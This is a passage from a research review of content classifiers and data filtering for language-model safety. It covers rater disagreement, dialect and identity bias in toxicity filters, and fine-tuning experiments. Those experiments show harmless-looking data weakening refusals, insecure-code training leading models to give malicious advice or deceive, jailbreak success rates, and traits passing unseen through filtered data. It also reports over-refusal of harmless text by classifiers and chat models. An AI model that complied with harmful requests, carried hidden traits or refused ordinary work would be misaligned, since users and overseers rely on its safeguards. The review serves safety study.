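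The experiment doesn't establish which labels were right. About 75% of the crowdworkers were White, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied raters' beliefs as well as their identities. In their first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their attitudes. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). The rater's race mattered less. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black participants gave these posts an average of 3.85 and White participants 3.59.

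Black and White participants did not differ significantly in their ratings of inoffensive posts in African American English. In a second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, conservative participants rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist than liberal participants did, although some of those posts also contained vulgar words.

A pool of raters balanced by race and gender could still lean heavily towards one set of attitudes. The published figures on LaMDA's raters cover age, ethnicity, education and several other characteristics, but not political views or attitudes to offensive speech.

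The researchers also compared people's judgements with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated more closely with the racism ratings given by people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those given by people who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers describe this part of their work as a pilot.

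### Careless errors, unclear rules and different values

Raters may disagree because someone has made a mistake, because a rule is unclear or because they hold different values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) argues that majority voting treats these causes alike, although they need different remedies.

A rater may click through too quickly, or judge the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. Better training and quality checks can reduce such errors. Careful raters can still disagree when a rule is ambiguous. A ban on offensive language, for instance, leaves it unclear whether a teacher may quote a slur to explain it. Developers can rewrite such a rule. But two raters who understand both the rule and the reply may still disagree about what is harmful. More training won't resolve that, so the developers have to decide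 whose judgement the filter will follow.

In practice the causes of disagreement overlap. A clearer rule could settle whether LaMDA's comedy recommendation to a depressed user counts as health advice, but whoever writes it would have to decide how cautious a chatbot should be with someone in distress. Raters may also have disagreed about the lynching tree reply because some missed the historical reference. If so, an explanation might have changed those raters' verdicts without changing their values.

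Asking raters to explain every label is expensive, and people often can't give their reasons accurately. Oesterling and colleagues instead train a small model of each rater from the labels alone. Software first records which of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, appear in a text. The model labels a text safe by default and learns which concepts, alone or together, lead that rater to call it unsafe. Researchers can then compare the rules that different raters seem to follow.

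These models were over 80% accurate at predicting the labels that language models gave when acting as raters. On DICES, they revealed both misread instructions and systematic differences between demographic groups. A consistent pattern makes random clicking unlikely, but a rater who has misunderstood the task can be just as consistent, so a person still has to interpret the result.

Quality checks can remove sincere disagreement. Homan and colleagues treated an unusually high rate of disagreement with others as one sign that a rater was unreliable. They inspected each flagged rater's answers by hand before excluding anyone, which reduces the risk. An automatic rule based on the same sign could discard the raters who notice a harm that most people miss.

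To measure how much a rater's background matters, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 user requests from 0 to 100. They chose many borderline requests. The request's content explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the model included interactions between traits. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to rate requests as more harmful.

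These are averages over many subjects, so the gap on a particular subject could still be wide. They also concern requests, and people might judge a chatbot's replies differently. But they suggest that recruiting by demographic group captures only a small part of why raters disagree.

### One label or the full spread of ratings

Developers have good reasons to use a single majority label. A filter must eventually accept or reject each reply, and a single label gives it a clear target. A majority label also suits rules that don't depend on the rater's opinion. If the policy forbids advice on drug doses, the filter should reject such advice even when a rater finds it useful.

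Voting also reduces random error. If each rater independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, a 2-of-3 vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Voting needs far fewer ratings than collecting a wide range of opinions. Three ratings for each of LaMDA's 48,348 labelled replies come to about 145,000, while 104 ratings for each would come to 5 million. With the 36,400 ratings that DICES collected on 350 conversations, a developer could have rated about 12,000 replies three times each. The greater variety of replies might improve a classifier more than extra opinions on the same few conversations.

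*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, describes majority voting as a major source of demographic discrimination because it treats minority views as noise. The review adds that standard agreement scores give developers an incentive to drop raters who dissent, and it favours training on the distribution of labels. This criticism is strongest where raters differ in their values and weaker where they make careless errors, since keeping every rating also keeps the mistakes.

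A classifier can learn from the distribution with a small change to its training loss. If a share *s* of raters object to a reply and the classifier gives it a probability *p* of being unsafe, the loss is

$$-\left[s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\right]$$

With majority labels, *s* is always 0 or 1, while the full ratings allow any share in between. In the worked example, a classifier that had learned the ratings perfectly would score the reply 0.26, and one trained on 2-of-3 votes would score it 0.17. Both would pass the reply at a threshold of 0.5, so keeping the spread of ratings doesn't change the decision here unless the developers also lower the threshold.

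With enough similar examples, the majority-trained classifier would also catch this reply at a threshold just below 0.17. The full ratings give the classifier more information per example, which helps when data is scarce. They also preserve a minority's objections when panels are large, whereas majority labels from 104 raters would push this reply's score close to zero.

Neither score shows whether one group strongly objects to a reply or every rater has a 26% chance of rejecting it. To tell these cases apart, developers have to record who gave each rating and train the classifier to predict the views of groups or individuals separately. They still have to decide how much weight to give each view. For instance, some people who rate an anti-Black post hold racist beliefs, and a developer may have good reason to give their ratings less weight.

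The evidence that keeping disagreement changes a classifier's decisions is mostly indirect. The dialect study shows that classifiers reproduce systematic patterns in their training labels, so different labels should lead to different decisions. Li and colleagues found that safety models adapted to individual raters predicted those raters' judgements significantly better, but still with much room for improvement. Aroyo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a shared network that learned each rater's labels separately improved hate speech detection.

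Predicting individual raters' judgments more accurately doesn't necessarily produce a better filter for everyone. Researchers could test this more directly by training two otherwise identical filters on the same chatbot replies, one with majority labels and the other with the separate ratings. They could then count the replies that the filters classify differently and ask the affected groups which decisions they prefer.

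An output filter could apply these predictions differently for different groups of users, but a developer who filters training data has to choose one standard for everyone.

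## Human audits: harms missed and harmless text removed

The raters' blind spots matter only if they change which text a classifier keeps or removes. Researchers can check this by having people read text the classifier has already scored. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the most thorough audits of this kind. The DeepMind researchers studied a general language model with 1.4 billion parameters, not a chatbot. They filtered its pre-training data, whereas Google used LaMDA's classifiers to filter fine-tuning data. Even if text is removed from the fine-tuning data, a model may have learned from similar text in pre-training.

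### Three data filters and one output filter

The researchers used Perspective API to score the roughly 365 million web documents in C4, a public collection. The score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it might drive someone out of a discussion. They removed every document scoring above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively.

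These thresholds are very low, since only 0.6% of the documents scored 0.5 or more. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 removed another 131 million documents, each with an estimated 5–10% chance of being toxic. If those estimates were right, at least nine in ten of them were harmless.

The output filter used a separate classifier, trained on online comments. The system generated up to four continuations of a prompt and stopped at the first that scored below 0.01. If none did, it used the one with the lowest score, so a toxic continuation could still get through.

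Welbl and colleagues tested the models by sampling 25 short continuations for each of 100,000 sentence openings taken from the web. The table gives the probability that at least one of an opening's 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective API.

| Filter | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Data filter, threshold 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Data filter, threshold 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
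| Data filter, threshold 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Output filter and data filter at 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Output filter and data filter at 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Even a fairly rare event will often occur at least once in 25 draws. If all toxic prompts were equally risky, 0.87 would mean that about 8% of single continuations were toxic, and 0.08 would mean about 0.3%. Prompts differ in risk, so the true shares would be somewhat higher.

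The output filter alone did better than the strictest data filter, without removing any training documents, and combining the two did better than either alone. However, Perspective API both selected the training data and scored the results, so the scores may overstate how well the data filters worked.

### What people made of the high scores

Welbl and colleagues showed human raters 300 continuations from each version of the model. At least three raters from a pool of 49 judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. The average human rating fell along with the average classifier score, so the filters did reduce toxicity.

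Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 for the unfiltered model and 0.48 across all versions. Both values are well above those in the DICES data but far from perfect. The instructions did not specify how to rate sarcasm, neutral reports of crime, or rudeness about Nazis.

Among continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75 for toxicity, the share that people considered toxic shrank as the filters got stronger, until most of these continuations were false positives. One false positive described a Belgian-style ale and scored 0.90. Another advertised lessons in double bass and bassoon and scored 0.95. The rank correlation between human ratings and Perspective API scores was 0.49 for the unfiltered model, 0.30 with the strictest data filter, and 0.17 when the output filter was added.

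This happens partly because filtering makes toxic output rarer. If a classifier has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, 90% of its flags are correct when 10% of a model's output is toxic, but only 29% are correct once filtering has cut the toxic share to 0.5%. A developer who kept filtering until nothing was flagged would end up removing mostly harmless text.

The false positives were also concentrated on certain subjects. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's flagged continuations, compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. With the strictest data filter, it appeared in 30.2% of flagged continuations. The share of flagged continuations containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic.

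### How a false positive becomes a gap in the model

When a data filter wrongly rejects a document, the model never learns from it. Losing one document makes little difference, but a classifier tends to repeat its mistakes, so the losses are concentrated in the same subjects and dialects.

African American English made up only about 0.07% of C4. In a separate sample of tweets, Perspective API scored 27.9% of those in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of those in White-aligned English. This difference is consistent with the bias that crowdworkers' labels can introduce. If a data filter kept 90% of other documents but only 60% of those in African American English, the dialect's share of the data would fall from 0.07% to about 0.047%, and a model trained on the same amount of text would be trained on a third less of the dialect.

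Filtering can also increase the share of hostile text in the remaining documents about a group. Suppose a dataset has 100 documents about gay people, of which 90 are harmless and 10 are politely hostile. If a classifier reacts to the word "gay" and removes 40% of the harmless documents but only 20% of the hostile ones, 54 harmless and 8 hostile documents remain, and the hostile share rises from 10% to 13%. This happens whenever the classifier's false-positive rate on a subject is higher than its recall on that subject.

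Welbl and colleagues compared the model's loss on tweets in African American English and White-aligned English. Loss is higher when the model predicts a text less well. Before filtering, the loss per token was 5.53 on the African American English tweets and 4.77 on the White-aligned ones, so the model gave the typical token in the first group a little less than half the probability it gave one in the second. Data filtering raised the loss on both, but more on African American English.

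The same happened with Wikipedia sentences about different groups of people. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on text about male and female actors (3.412 and 3.414), and filtering made it worse at text about women. Of the four ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterward. So the filter did not simply exaggerate the model's existing weaknesses.

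The strictest data filter also reduced general ability. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from long passages, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, while an unfiltered model less than a third of the size scored 41.9%. All versions trained for the same number of steps, and the researchers saw no sign of overfitting, so the drop probably came more from which documents were removed than from how few were left. Human raters still found the filtered model's continuations almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as the unfiltered model's.

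Safety filtering is meant to raise a model's loss on toxic text. With the strictest threshold, loss rose by 0.90 on documents that scored at least 0.5 for toxicity and by only 0.17 on those that scored below 0.1. Loss also rose on Wikipedia sentences about actresses, which is harder to justify.

Loss can also fail to reveal a gap. Suppose an output filter almost always rejects text about female actors and accepts it with a tiny probability ε. The filter cuts the probability of any such text by a factor of at most 1/ε. Spread over *n* tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by no more than

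$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

If ε is one in 100 million and the text is 100 tokens long, the limit is 0.18, about the same as the modest increase on civil text above, even though the system would almost never write about an actress. Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large difference in loss between groups is evidence of bias, but that a model with a small difference isn't necessarily fair.

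Classifier scores can also exaggerate harm. By these scores, the strictly filtered model was more likely to produce something toxic when prompted with tweets in African American English (0.22) than with tweets in White-aligned English (0.14). When people rated 100 continuations for each dialect, average toxicity was 0.02 for African American English and 0.04 for White-aligned English, a difference within the margin of error. The classifier probably caused at least part of the apparent gap.

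### Other methods, the same groups

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021, a different team from the one that tested BlenderBot) compared four detoxification methods on GPT-2 medium, an older general language model. The first was further training on comments labelled non-toxic, which resembles filtering fine-tuning data. The second, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state during generation. The third, GeDi, combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model. The fourth, output filtering, generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

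Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely options for the next token. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned a minority identity.

Stronger GeDi settings made the bias worse. Without GeDi, perplexity on tweets in African American English was about three times that on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. With stronger settings, the ratio rose to almost 400. That last setting was extreme, and the models had learned about toxicity from news-site comments but were tested on tweets, which explains some of the increase in perplexity for both dialects. The difference between the dialects is harder to explain this way, because the two sets of tweets were matched in meaning.

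The researchers gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in African American English and 50 in White-aligned English. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, and all except further training made the text less fluent. Quality was consistently lower for African American English, especially in staying on topic. Crowdworkers judged GeDi's continuations more on topic than GPT-2's only half as often for these prompts as for those in White-aligned English. A user who writes in African American English may therefore find that the model keeps going off topic, a problem that toxicity scores don't measure.

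The crowdworkers in this study noticed a loss of quality that Welbl and colleagues' raters mostly did not. The methods differed, and the raters were also asked different questions. Choosing the better of two texts can reveal small differences that may be missed when raters judge only whether a single text is comprehensible.

Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the toxicity data that all four methods use. Crowdworkers' labels in these data have a dialect bias. The data also contain a lot of real abuse aimed at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in text labelled toxic. A classifier can then learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse.

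### Current classifiers on conversations

Both studies are from 2021, and classifiers have changed a great deal since. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four dedicated safety classifiers on about 200 labelled items, half of them harmful, from each of six existing datasets. The datasets include conversations, question-and-answer pairs and single statements. A miss rate is one minus recall. The last column applies the formula for the residual unsafe rate to the 13.5% base rate among LaMDA's labelled replies.

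| Classifier | False alarms | Misses | Unsafe after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 5.4% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 7.5% |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 3.1% |

These error rates come from items chosen to be difficult, so the last column is only illustrative. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because each model's training data overlapped with one of the datasets. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which explains many of its misses.

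Hu also tested general-purpose language models as classifiers. On the conversation dataset, Gemma 2 wrongly flagged 7% of harmless items and missed 13% of harmful ones. OLMo 2 flagged only 2% of the harmless items but missed 66% of the harmful ones, while Llama 3.1 flagged 86% and missed 16%. With about 100 items of each kind, a rate could be off by several points, but not by enough to explain these differences. These are fairly small open models, and the larger of the two Qwen models tested had an error rate of 6% on both harmless and harmful items.

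Longer and more intimate conversations involve other harms. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) collected 2,123 conversations that users of the companion chatbot Replika posted on Reddit. A person labelled each one as harmless or as one of eight kinds of harm, and 20 language models tried to predict the label. Accuracy ranged from 26% for Llama 3 8B to 86% for GPT-4o. Most models did well on explicit harm, struggled with manipulation, and too often flagged harmless conversations.

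The researchers included only conversations that at least four of six screening models had already flagged. The harmless conversations were therefore the ones most likely to cause false alarms, and the set left out any harm that most of the screening models had overlooked. In ordinary use, false alarms would probably be less common, and misses could be more common. A single annotator labeled the conversations and revised the labels after seeing the models' predictions, which probably made the models look more accurate.

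In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), human annotators found that models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, by an amount that depended on the harm. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and strongest against copyright and similar violations. Language-model judges still needed human checks for subtle harms.

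### Whether the old biases have shrunk

Some classifiers now raise very few false alarms on plain harmless text. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 for *Lost in Moderation* (2025). On a set of mostly machine-written statements about minorities, Perspective API wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones, many of which contained no slur.

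Identity words still affected the scores. The researchers swapped a term for a majority group with one for a minority and kept the rest of each sentence the same. The word "gay" raised the average hate score by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's service was the least biased in this test. Google's general moderation service was among the worst in another part of the audit, where it flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

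Dialect bias also persists, though its direction varies. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had a language model rewrite requests to an image generator in five English dialects, then ran text filters on them. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but it raised fewer false alarms in Jamaican English than in standard English. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged only 0.2% of harmless requests in standard English, but its detection rate for harmful requests was 3.1 percentage points lower in African American English and 4.6 points lower in Jamaican English. Random typing errors that changed the text by a similar amount did not have the same effect, so the filters were reacting to the dialect itself. The study tested image requests rather than conversation, and the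 language model may have exaggerated the dialects' features.

Modern classifiers would still remove a lot of text about minorities from training data. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four pre-training filters and three newer safety classifiers on sentences from the web. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 30.1% of sentences that mentioned women and 19.4% of those that mentioned men.

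Those figures cover only sentences that at least one older filter had flagged, and some of the difference may arise because pornography and sex adverts mention women more often. Human judgement is a better guide. Two linguistics students annotated 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the newer classifiers flagged and 88.5% of those the older filters flagged. But the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these shares would be lower in a random sample. Two students also can't represent everyone who might be affected.

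Chat models can be similarly over-cautious without a separate filter. According to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama 3 8B refused 2.8% of the harmless prompts from BOLD, the collection of Wikipedia sentences that Welbl and colleagues used. It treated one statement of pride in Jewish heritage as potentially discriminatory. The audit doesn't establish whether filtered data, safety training or something else caused the refusals.

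The biases have shrunk in some products and remain in others. It is hard to say how much they have shrunk, because these audits did not run classifiers from 2021 and 2026 on the same text. A lower false-alarm rate may also result only from a higher threshold.

### Softer thresholds, balanced data and better classifiers

Defenders of filtering can reply that much of the damage came from extreme settings, and Welbl and colleagues' results support this. The mildest data filter, with a threshold of 0.2, kept 85% of the documents and lowered LAMBADA accuracy only from 50.1% to 48.5%. Loss on the most toxic documents rose 60% as much as under the strictest filter, but loss on the most civil ones rose less than a fifth as much. Combined with the output filter, the mildest filter cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 to 0.16. The strictest combination cut it to 0.08, but many developers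 would accept the higher rate to avoid the strictest filter's damage.

Welbl and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.7 to 0.9 is more advisable for moderating comments. A threshold in that range would have removed fewer than 0.6% of C4 documents. They didn't train a model on data filtered so lightly, so the effect of such filtering on toxicity is unknown.

The right threshold also depends on how common harm is and how much a miss costs. Hu adds up the two errors as

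$$(1-\pi) \times \text{false-alarm rate} + \pi\lambda \times \text{miss rate}$$

where π is the base rate and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as costly and 1% of replies are unsafe, ShieldGemma has a lower cost than WildGuard (0.09 against 0.14). If 10% are unsafe, its cost is more than twice as high (0.54 against 0.23). A developer could therefore reasonably use a cautious filter on conversations with people who are trying to provoke the model and a more permissive one elsewhere. A data filter needs another term in the sum, for the loss of coverage when false alarms fall repeatedly on the same group.

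Balancing the training data is a more direct way to reduce the bias. Kim and colleagues retrained the open-source filter with equal numbers of examples from standard English and each of the five dialects, without increasing the total, and the gap between dialects shrank. Most of the improvement came from the balancing, and less came from a more elaborate training method that concentrates on the group with the worst results. However, the training and test requests came from the same machine-translated collection, and real examples of harmful and harmless text in a minority dialect are scarce.

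Classifiers built for particular users or languages can also miss fewer harms. In *YouthSafe* (2025), a classifier trained on risks to young people missed fewer unsafe replies than existing ones in all 11 categories of risk. The comparison focused on misses, so it doesn't show whether the classifier wrongly flagged more harmless replies. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that a modest amount of fine-tuning on culturally specific examples improved models' safety in African languages, although its authors call for more work on how well the gains generalise. The BlenderBot classifier trained on adversarial conversations remains one of the clearer cases of progress on both missed harms and false alarms.

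Hu gives two statements that show why a new threshold isn't always enough. Llama 3.1 and Mistral flagged a person's description of coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OLMo 2 did not flag a polite argument for keeping disabled children out of public schools. If a classifier scores the first statement as more harmful than the second, any threshold strict enough to remove the second will also remove the first.

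## Training experiments: what passes through a content filter

Developers care about how a model behaves after training, but even a classifier that makes no errors scores only the training text. Researchers can train a model only on examples that look safe and then test whether the model is safe.

These experiments mostly use newer assistants, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which had already learned to refuse harmful requests. Many of the filters use language models as judges or measure a model's internal activity, instead of using classifiers trained on crowdworkers' ratings. The experiments therefore test how filtered data affects a model, but they don't test how well LaMDA's pipeline worked.

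### Harmless-looking data that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning an assistant on ordinary questions and answers can make it more likely to answer harmful questions. *Follow the Gradient* describes earlier work in which He and colleagues selected 100 examples with no harmful content. Fine-tuning on them raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The formula for filtered data leaves out such effects.

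Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, developed a method called LARF to find such examples. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers strengthened or weakened one layer at a time by 10% or 20% and counted how many harmless requests the model then wrongly refused. In Llama 3.1, the 13th layer had the largest effect. They recorded that layer's average activations for harmful answers to a set of requests, *r*<sub>unsafe</sub>, and for refusals of the same requests, *r*<sub>safe</sub>. A training example with activations *r* gets the risk score

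$$\cos(r, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r, r_{\text{safe}})$$

where the cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

Llama 3.1 originally gave harmful answers to 3.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. Fine-tuning it on even 1,000 random examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, raised that rate to 18.5%. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples with the highest risk scores raised it to 39%, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 with the lowest scores reduced it to zero.

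Removing the risky examples helped less than one would expect from these figures. The researchers took 10,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering code, medicine and mathematics, and dropped the 2,000 with the highest scores. They trained three assistants on each dataset and had GPT-4o grade the answers to harmful requests. Compared with random selection, the share of answers with the worst grade fell in eight of the nine combinations, by at most 6 percentage points (from 37.5% to 31.5% for Qwen 2.5 trained on code), and stayed the same in the ninth (14.5% for Llama 3.1 trained on mathematics). The effect is therefore probably real but small. Li and colleagues argue that toxicity filters are not designed to catch this kind of data, but these comparisons did not include a toxicity filter.

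### The examples a content filter rates safest

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 as a content filter. They used it to rank the examples in Alpaca and in Dolly, another general instruction dataset, by how likely each was to be unsafe. They then fine-tuned three assistants on the 1,000 examples it rated safest. The table shows the percentage of DirectHarm4's plainly harmful requests that each assistant answered harmfully.

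| Model | Before fine-tuning | 1,000 random Dolly examples | 1,000 rated safest by Llama Guard | 1,000 rated safest by DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8 | 37.0 | 66.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.0 | 21.5 | 55.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.5 | 26.8 | 51.0 | 10.2 |

In this test, all three assistants answered more than half of the harmful requests after training only on the examples that Llama Guard was most confident were safe.

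Llama Guard's choices also look worse than random ones, but this difference is doubtful because, in LARF's version of the experiment, the same three assistants answered 51–55% of these requests after training on random samples of Dolly. The examples that look safest may therefore be about as risky as any others in Dolly. On Alpaca, Llama Guard's choices did better than random ones for both Llama models and about the same for Qwen, so its scores contain some useful information.

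Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to a rise in compliance. They took the difference between a model's activations when it answered harmful requests and when it refused them, and called this a "compliance direction". Fine-tuning on harmless data moved the model along this direction. Its activations for harmful and harmless requests remained clearly separate, so it could still tell them apart. DataShield scores each training example by how far it would push the model towards compliance.

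High-scoring examples tended to have long answers to open-ended questions, such as requests for ideas. Low-scoring examples more often involved classifying something or finding a fact in a supplied passage. Not all of the risky data was entirely innocent. One of the highest-ranked examples explained how to fake a fever to skip school.

The researchers also removed the riskiest 20% of 10,000 Alpaca examples and trained on the rest. This test did not include Llama Guard. The figures are again percentages of DirectHarm4 requests answered harmfully.

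| Model | Before fine-tuning | All 10,000 examples | Riskiest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8 | 23.8 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.0 | 61.8 | 32.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.5 | 61.8 | 26.8 |

Filtering recovered much of the lost safety, but two of the three models remained far less safe than before training. Training on Dolly reduced safety more. Llama 3.1 answered 80.5% of the requests after training on all of Dolly and 47% after training on the filtered version.

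### The same data, different models

The same Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful answers by 11 percentage points in Llama 3 and by about 50 in the other two models. A developer who tested a dataset only on Llama 3 could conclude that it was fairly harmless, even if it would make Qwen give many more harmful answers.

Some of the published figures may be attached to the wrong model. The LARF paper reports starting rates on HarmBench of 9.5% for Llama 3 and 3.5% for Llama 3.1, but Zhang and colleagues report the reverse. On three tests, their results for Qwen trained on all of the Dolly data also match to the second decimal the results for Llama 3 with another filtering method, which suggests a copying error. Such mistakes would not remove the large differences on Alpaca, but they might change which model was resistant.

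A different paper also named *DataShield* (2026) supports the general finding. Wu, Qi and colleagues argue that a risk score from one model may not hold for another, so they averaged the scores from three. They then filtered Alpaca and trained four models that they hadn't used for scoring. The share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI, another safety test, fell from 62.0% to 17.2% for Phi-3 Medium and from 24.2% to 8.8% for Gemma 3 12B. After training on the unfiltered data, Phi-3 gave harmful answers more than twice as often as Gemma, although some of that gap may have existed before fine-tuning.

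Averaging the scores worked better than scoring with a single model. After filtering with LARF, 26.3% of Phi-3's answers were harmful. Wu and colleagues also tried keeping every example and excluding only the riskiest passages from the training loss, which lowered the figure to 11.2%. Neither approach changed results on a general usefulness test much.

### How to trace a behaviour to its training examples

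The method in *Follow the Gradient* starts from the behaviour that developers want to prevent and looks for the examples that would encourage it. A gradient describes how a model's loss on a text changes as each of its weights changes. Training on an example *z* moves the weights a small step, of size η, against that example's gradient. To a first approximation, the loss on some harmful reply *h* then changes by

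$$\Delta L(h) \approx -\eta\, \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(h)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the loss on *h* falls. Training on *z* therefore makes the harmful reply more probable, even if the two texts are about different subjects.

A full gradient contains as many numbers as the model has weights, so storing one for every example would be impractical. The researchers calculated gradients only for the last four blocks of the network and compressed them to 64 numbers per layer. This took about an hour on eight H100 chips for the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning dataset.

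The researchers first tried the method on a puzzling earlier finding that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give malicious advice or deceive people in conversations unrelated to programming. They collected harmful answers from two such models, then measured how closely the gradients of those answers matched the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples.

The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. Both models had already learned the bad behaviour, so the results show that a developer can trace its cause afterwards, not that they could have predicted it.

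For the filtering experiment, the researchers compared the gradient of each Tulu 3 example with those of 43,469 unsafe replies from another dataset, and removed the 20% of examples with the most similar gradients. For comparison, they instead had the language model Qwen 3 8B grade every example for safety, and removed the worst 20%. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when software added a computed string of characters to each harmful request.

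| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

For the three small models, the content judge did little or no better than no filtering, while the gradient filter cut successful attacks by 7 to 11 points. In the larger model, the judge achieved well over half of the gradient filter's improvement, and even random removal achieved some. Against a second kind of attack, which spreads the harmful request over a conversation, the gradient filter's gains were 3 to 7 points. The filtered models did not refuse many more harmless requests, and they performed about as well on most tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

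All the gradients used for filtering came from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, yet the filtered data also helped the Llama and Olmo models. Some of the same examples therefore seem to be risky for different models, even though a dataset can harm some models more than others.

### Failed code, simple sums and "hi"

The gradient filter removed some unexpected examples. In one mathematics subset, the removed examples were 1.7 times as likely as the kept ones to contain an error message from a failed Python program. The filter also tended to remove short programming tasks and arithmetic word problems, such as working out a tree's age. One removed conversation consisted of "hi" and an offer of help. The filter was more likely to remove English conversations than those in other languages, although earlier researchers had often blamed non-English data for weakening safety.

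The judge removed about 15.5% of each of the three main mathematics subsets, whereas the gradient filter removed between 7.9% and 19.4%, depending on the subset.

*Follow the Gradient* suggests that direct answers may teach a general habit of complying immediately, but says the patterns are not established. For instance, nobody has yet removed only the failed programs from the training data and measured whether the model became safer.

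The methods also flag different kinds of data as risky. LARF and DataShield both flagged unusually long answers, and LARF's were often lists. The gradient filter more often removed direct answers, and the examples it removed were clearly shorter in 6 of the 11 main subsets. Differences between the datasets may explain part of this, but a simple rule such as "delete long lists" is unlikely to work everywhere.

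### Traits with no visible sign in the data

People can at least read a failed program and speculate about its effect. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which there is nothing to read. They called it subliminal learning, and the basic experiment works like this:

1. **Teacher.** The researchers instruct a language model to love owls.
2. **Data.** The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
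3. **Filter.** Software removes any output that refers to the trait.
4. **Student.** A fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists.
5. **Test.** The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite, although it was trained only on the teacher's numbers. Cloud and colleagues also studied teachers with harmful tendencies, and data made up of code or written reasoning.

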